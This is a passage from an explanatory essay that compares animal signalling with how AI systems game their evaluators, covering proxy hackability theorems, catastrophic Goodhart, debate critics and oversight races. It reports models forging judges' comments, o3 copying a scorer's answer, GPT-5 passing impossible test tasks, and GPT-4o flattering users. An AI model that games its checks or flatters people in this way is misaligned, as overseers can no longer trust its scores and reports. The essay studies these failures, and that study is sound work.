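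Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing this when they told both debaters to mislead a weakened judge, the solver by giving wrong answers and the critic by defending them. The solver soon ignored the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary debate, although the critic kept inventing errors. The researchers call this a fairly mild test because a model may abandon an instruction in its prompt more easily than a goal it learned in training. The debaters were also still scored against each other, and neither could gain anything except points from the judge's mistake.

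Using a critic from another developer makes the two systems less likely to share an aim, but in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, ready-made critics that hadn't trained alongside the solver did no better than no critic. A developer may therefore have to train a separate critic against each new model. The critic would need to be capable enough to find the model's mistakes without acquiring the same aims.

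## What the cases share, and which channels must degrade

The same six questions apply to a stag's roar and to a debate between AI systems. "Attempts" in the table is the number of tries a sender gets while the check stays roughly the same.

| Channel | What ties the signal to quality | What a faker loses | Can the sender predict the check? | Does the receiver adapt? | Attempts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
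| Peacock's train | Display hurts weak males more (disputed) | Chance of survival | Yes | Over generations | Few | Honest in models; mixed evidence on the burden |
| Written job application | Able applicants write good ones more easily | Almost nothing since ChatGPT | Yes | Yes, employers discounted it | Many | Informative before ChatGPT, much less so after |
| Stag's roar | Length of the throat | Can't fake past the limit | Yes | Over generations | Many roars, one throat | All exaggerate, but size still shows |
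| Wasp's face | Rivals fight and punish bluffers | Fights with stronger rivals | Yes | Over generations | One face, many rivals | Honest in some places; disputed |
| Host's egg | Each female's own pattern | The egg | No | Over generations | One or so per nest | Drongos reject an estimated 93.7% of cuckoo eggs |
| Cuckoo chick's begging | Loud begging draws predators and harms siblings | Little, as it has no siblings there | Yes | Hardly | Many calls a day | Warblers feed it like a brood of four |
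| Paid comparisons | Annotators' judgement | Nothing, unless they notice | Largely | Only if developers retrain | Very many | Score rises after quality has peaked |
| User ratings | Users' satisfaction | A good rating, if they notice | Yes, from what users reveal | Slowly | Very many | GPT-4o update flattered users |
| Public votes | Voters' preferences | Votes, if they notice | Their taste, but not their questions | The site corrects for style | Dozens of versions | Tuned Llama 4 came 2nd, the released one 32nd |
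| Approval before the act | Overseer's forecast | The score for that step | Partly | Not in the experiments | Very many | Multi-step tricks stopped paying |
| Approval after the outcome | What the customer received | A good later rating | Yes | Not in the experiments | Very many | Buyers did better; some faults stayed hidden |
| Program tests | Output on the tested inputs | Nothing, unless someone looks | Yes, unless hidden | Developers repair tests | Very many | GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks |
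| Proof checker | Every step must follow a rule | The proof fails | Yes, completely | Developers fix bugs | Unlimited | Held for the Riemann proof; a bug let one false proof through |
| Debate | A rival gains by exposing faults | The debate | Partly | The rival does, the judge doesn't | Very many | Small but stable gain in accuracy |

How much a faker loses predicts the outcome better than any other column. A cuckoo with a mismatched egg loses the egg, and a prover without a valid argument gets nothing from a sound checker. A freelancer who lets ChatGPT tailor an application loses almost nothing, and neither does a cuckoo chick that begs like a whole brood, and these are the signals that now mislead receivers.

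The entries in the predictability column differ because some checks cover more of the quality than others. A test samples a few inputs, so a program can pass by handling only those, and hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating. Drongos are safer because a cuckoo can't know which pattern it will face. Predictable checks can also be hard to fake. A stag's rivals always listen for the same thing, and anyone can read Lean's rules, but knowing the rules of a sound proof checker doesn't help a prover pass without a valid proof.

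Whether the receiver adapts doesn't explain which checks work either. Reed warblers still feed cuckoo chicks after evolving alongside cuckoos for a long time, and the rules of logic still work without having changed. Adaptation helps most when the check has gaps, as with the prinias, whose eggs changed in appearance as cuckoo finches' forgeries came to resemble them. The number of attempts likewise matters only if the check has gaps, because each attempt can reveal one.

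These cases are not a random sample. Biologists mostly study signals that animals still use, because a display that stopped working long ago has left no receivers to study. AI researchers, by contrast, study channels that have been under attack for only a few years. John and colleagues note that economic and ecological models usually describe an equilibrium, where any divergence between measure and goal has already stabilized, but many real systems are still changing. Deer may therefore look more honest than chatbots partly because their signals have been under attack for much longer.

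### Proxies that nobody can hack

Mathematical results can help because they don't depend on which cases happened to survive. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to optimize a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what we want. A policy is a complete rule for how a system behaves, and a proxy is hackable if it ranks some policy above another that is truly better. Raising the score on an unhackable proxy can never make things worse.

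Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but she rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, this proxy is unhackable. A plan that scores higher than another cleans at least one more rewarded room and loses at most 1 by skipping the kitchen, so it is never worth less to her. If she rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, which is worth more to her.

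Even the safe version fails once the robot can clean a room on only some days. Cleaning the attic every other day and doing nothing else scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5. Cleaning the kitchen every day scores 0 and is worth 1, so the worse plan gets the higher proxy score.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If a system can vary its behaviour continuously, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof is easiest for a system that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two policies. If a proxy is unhackable and not useless, some policy is best by both measures and some policy is worst by both. Suppose another policy has the same true value as a mixture that follows the best policy 60% of the time and the worst policy otherwise, but the same score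 as a 40% mixture. A 50% mixture then has a higher score than this policy but a lower true value, so the proxy is hackable. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so the two measures rank all policies alike.

The result also holds among policies that score close to the maximum, so ignoring badly performing policies doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues found that it does not hold for a finite list of policies, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this finding by adding a condition on how the listed policies differ, but the condition rules out only unusual cases.

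A sound proof checker fits the exception for proxies that rank policies correctly when the goal is a valid proof of one particular statement, because it accepts exactly what the user wants. If the user wants interesting mathematics, the checker is as hackable as any other proxy, since a prover could produce endless valid proofs of dull theorems.

For other channels, the theorem proves only that a harmful change exists, not that training would ever make it. A dish-washing robot could in principle do more good by neglecting the dishes and solving climate change, and that possibility alone makes its proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

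*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more forgiving definition. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving, is hackable only if the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under suitable assumptions, a proxy repaired with feedback can avoid being hackable in this sense. The guarantee is useful but modest, since a chatbot that learned to flatter without becoming less helpful overall than its starting version would still satisfy it.

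Simulated outcomes have a similar problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers an agent that plans using a model of how the world responds to its actions. If the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, nearly any error that changes how the model ranks policies also makes it rank some worse policy above a better one. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies guarantees a way to avoid this problem for rewards, but not for world models. A developer who replaces real purchases with simulated ones should therefore expect a capable assistant to find purchases that go well only in the simulation.

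The danger is smaller when the agent looks less far ahead. If only the immediate reward counts, errors about later events don't matter. For an agent that does look ahead, the paper derives a "safe horizon" within which exploitation, under a relaxed definition that tolerates small errors, can't occur. This favours rewarding an agent one step at a time, although the overseer's own forecast can still be wrong.

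### Rare answers with enormous scores

How badly a hackable proxy fails depends partly on how large its errors can get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a chatbot's score as its true quality plus an error, which can be light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, become rare at least exponentially fast as they get larger. Heavy-tailed errors become rare more slowly, so enormous ones occasionally occur.

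A KL penalty, which discourages drift from the original chatbot, does little against heavy-tailed errors in the reward model. Suppose the reward model overrates an answer from the original chatbot by more than t points with probability 1/t², which is a heavy tail. If the chatbot starts writing answers that are overrated by more than 10,000 points once in every 1,000 answers, its average score rises by at least 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.01. By comparison, picking the better of two answers produces a divergence of 0.19. If the chatbot instead writes answers that are overrated by more than a million points once in every 100,000 answers, the average score still rises by at least 10, and the divergence falls below 0.0002.

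Almost all the other answers stay the same, so the true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors, the average score can rise by any amount in this way, however small the allowed divergence from the original chatbot, while quality gets no better. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

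The same trick requires a large divergence when errors have a light tail. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), getting one answer in 1,000 overrated by 10,000 points would take a divergence of about 10, as much as picking the best of 60,000 answers. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

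They found the same contrast when a developer keeps every answer that scores above a threshold. If the scorer's error is light-tailed and independent, the average quality of the surviving answers keeps rising as the threshold rises. With heavy-tailed error, it eventually falls back to where it started, because nearly every surviving answer passed because of a huge scoring error.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test with random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. Replacing 1% of answers with the best text they found would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. Both models are small and old by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about the reward models developers use now.

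A developer can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the score, but a cap doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking. In Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment, scores could never exceed 1, yet the answers still got worse without a critic. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result depends on errors being independent of quality, which they say is probably not true in practice. If a model can earn votes by forging the judge's comments, it has less incentive to solve the problem.

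### When some senders are better at gaming

The discussion so far has covered one system and one score. An employer or a leaderboard compares many senders, and some are better than others at raising a score without improving what it measures. In the model from *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), each sender has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can go beyond it. The receiver sees only the result. As the stakes rise, the receiver learns more from it about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

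A simpler calculation shows how much this can matter. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves with an average of zero, then

expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Suppose both variances are 1. A sender with a score of 3 then has an expected quality of 1.5. If higher stakes lead people to game the measure, raising the error variance to 4, the same score implies an expected quality of only 0.6. A receiver who wants an expected quality of 1.5 now needs a score of 7.5. Only about one sender in 2,500 scores that high, whereas one in 59 used to reach 3.

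The loss comes from differences in how much senders game the signal. If every sender added exactly 2 points, the receiver could subtract 2 and lose nothing, as with the colobus monkeys' roars.

Frankel and Kartik found that a signal can also deteriorate when more observers see it, becoming less informative for those who already relied on it. For example, a benchmark that a developer's own researchers use to track progress may become less useful to them once customers start choosing products by it.

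But higher stakes don't always make a measure worse. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, studied a standardized test in Brazil that similar students took either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as a high-stakes entrance exam for top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students grew when the stakes were high, which suggests that the richer ones prepared more. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at university. Perhaps some students hardly tried when the stakes were low, or preparing for the test taught skills they later needed. In either case, some of what looks like gaming would reflect qualities that universities wanted. The higher stakes also widened inequality, so the more accurate signal wasn't better in every respect.

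Where senders differ only in quality, higher stakes can leave a signal perfectly informative and still do damage. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculated what share of the available gains senders use up on signalling when every quality sends a different signal. For a standard class of models, the share is

β / (β + σ)

where β measures how strongly the reward responds to perceived quality, and σ how strongly a sender's cost advantage grows with true quality. If the two are equal, senders waste half of the gains. If β is three times σ, they waste three-quarters. In a contest where only one of N candidates wins, the share is (N − 1)/N, or 90% with ten candidates. These are models in which honest senders do pay for their signals. A developer who can punish fakers without burdening honest work has a way to avoid some of this waste.

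### Peacocks and performance indicators

John and colleagues go much further than these models and treat peacock tails, exam scores, company targets and addiction as examples of one process, which they call proxy failure. They argue that nobody can avoid it by rewarding the goal directly, because a complex goal is usually impossible to observe in full, nobody can foresee all the consequences of an action, and choosing between options requires ranking them.

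They add that proxies often escalate instead of collapsing, and give the example of early pregnancy in primates and horses. Mothers' bodies seem to have once used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved a similar hormone, mothers came to require more of it, and embryos now produce huge amounts. McCoy and Haig, who described this "proxy treadmill" in 2020, compared it to employers who add new selection criteria to job interviews after grades have inflated.

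One lesson from economics is that the easier it is for employees to distort a measure, the less their pay should depend on it, which may be why so many firms pay fixed wages. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o fits this lesson.

One weakness of the general theory is that applying it requires knowing whose goal the proxy is supposed to serve. Fisher's idea was that peahens go on preferring long trains because their sons will then be attractive. In that case, the train fails as a proxy if the peahen's goal is healthy chicks, but it still works if her goal is grandchildren, as long as other peahens share her taste. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, argues more generally that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how widely one views the system. A flattering chatbot may succeed for a company that wants people to return but fail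 for someone who wanted an honest opinion of a business plan.

Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers, two psychologists who commented on the article, point out that some agents understand the goal and still exploit the wording. For example, a landlord asks a tenant to do some weeding, and the tenant pulls out three weeds and stops. They suggest that a reminder such as "you know what I mean" can close the loophole among people, but wouldn't help with a machine that only optimizes the score it was given. OpenAI's o3 copied the scorer's answer, but when METR asked, it recognised that this wasn't what the user intended. Understanding what people mean therefore isn't enough to stop a system from exploiting the scorer.

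John and colleagues expect competition to limit proxy failure inside a company, because a firm whose targets drift too far from profit may go bankrupt. The researcher Milind Watve replies that academia lacks this check. Universities and funders also judge research by publications and citations, so nobody higher up can see clearly whether the science is good. AI companies do face competition, but if customers choose chatbots by the same impressions that produce a thumbs-up, the market rewards flattery too.

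### What follows about optimization

Discussions of reward hacking often merge three claims for which the evidence is quite different: that a fixed proxy fails under unlimited optimization, that it fails under the optimization developers actually use, and that an evaluator who keeps updating must also fail.

Some fixed proxies survive unlimited optimization. An error that adds the same amount to every score stays harmless however hard the proxy is optimized, and a sound proof checker stays reliable for a correctly stated theorem. Failure becomes much more likely when the proxy leaves out something valuable that competes for the same resources. Skalse and colleagues cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that under certain economic assumptions, optimizing such a proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low. For example, a robot with a limited battery that earns points only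 for cleaning the attic and the bedroom may keep polishing them and never reach the kitchen. Most requests to AI systems leave out something of this kind, so unlimited optimization would probably ruin most of the channels in the table.

Theorems about unlimited optimization can't settle what happens at ordinary levels of optimization. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. They also cited experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. More worryingly, a later model, studied by Kenton and colleagues, was routinely forging the judge's comments within the first third of training when there was no critic. But Gao and colleagues' chatbots improved for some time before they got worse, and a developer who stops near the peak keeps most of the benefit. Finding the peak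 requires a measure of quality that training doesn't optimize, and for research proposals or life advice, such a measure may not exist.

The theorems all hold the proxy fixed, so they don't show that an evaluator who updates it must lose. *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals* (Harris, 2024) suits this case better. It compares how fast receivers change their preferences, how fast senders increase the signal, and how fast senders find easier ways to produce it. Models in which costly signals remain stable usually assume that the effort needed to produce the signal stays fixed and that receivers can abandon a signal once it has inflated. If senders can also reduce that effort, even a signal that is hard to produce at first may inflate. ChatGPT made written applications easier to produce almost overnight, whereas peacocks would need many generations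 to evolve a train that takes less energy to grow.

The race between an AI system and its evaluator also depends on relative speed. Suppose that a model discovers new tricks at random, on average once every ten weeks, and that developers need two weeks to find and fix each one. The chance that at least one trick works at any given moment is

1 − e^(−2/10) ≈ 18%

If the model discovers a trick every week and fixes still take two weeks, the chance rises to 86%. If developers also make fixes ten times faster, it returns to 18%. Automated evaluators could keep up, but people who review work by hand can't speed up nearly as much as the models they review.

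This calculation assumes that the supply of tricks never runs out and that fixing one doesn't create another. Neither assumption holds everywhere. Lean's kernel is small, so its developers may eventually find nearly all its bugs, and each repair is permanent. After a leaderboard corrects for length and emojis, models can still gain votes through other features that voters like. Retraining reward models on fresh human judgements helped less with each round. Tricks can also spread between senders. In the simulation in *Understanding Proxy Failure*, shortcuts spread faster and lasted longer when well-connected agents found them first.

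An evaluator can also tolerate a lot of faking if being fooled does less harm than ignoring an honest signal. Many harmless animals copy the bright warning colours of poisonous ones, and predators still avoid both, because they lose only some easy meals by doing so, while eating a poisonous animal could kill them. The risks are reversed for someone deciding whether to give an AI system control of a power station. Rejecting a sound system wastes money, but approving a bad one could be disastrous, so a signal that many systems can fake is of little use even if most of them are honest.
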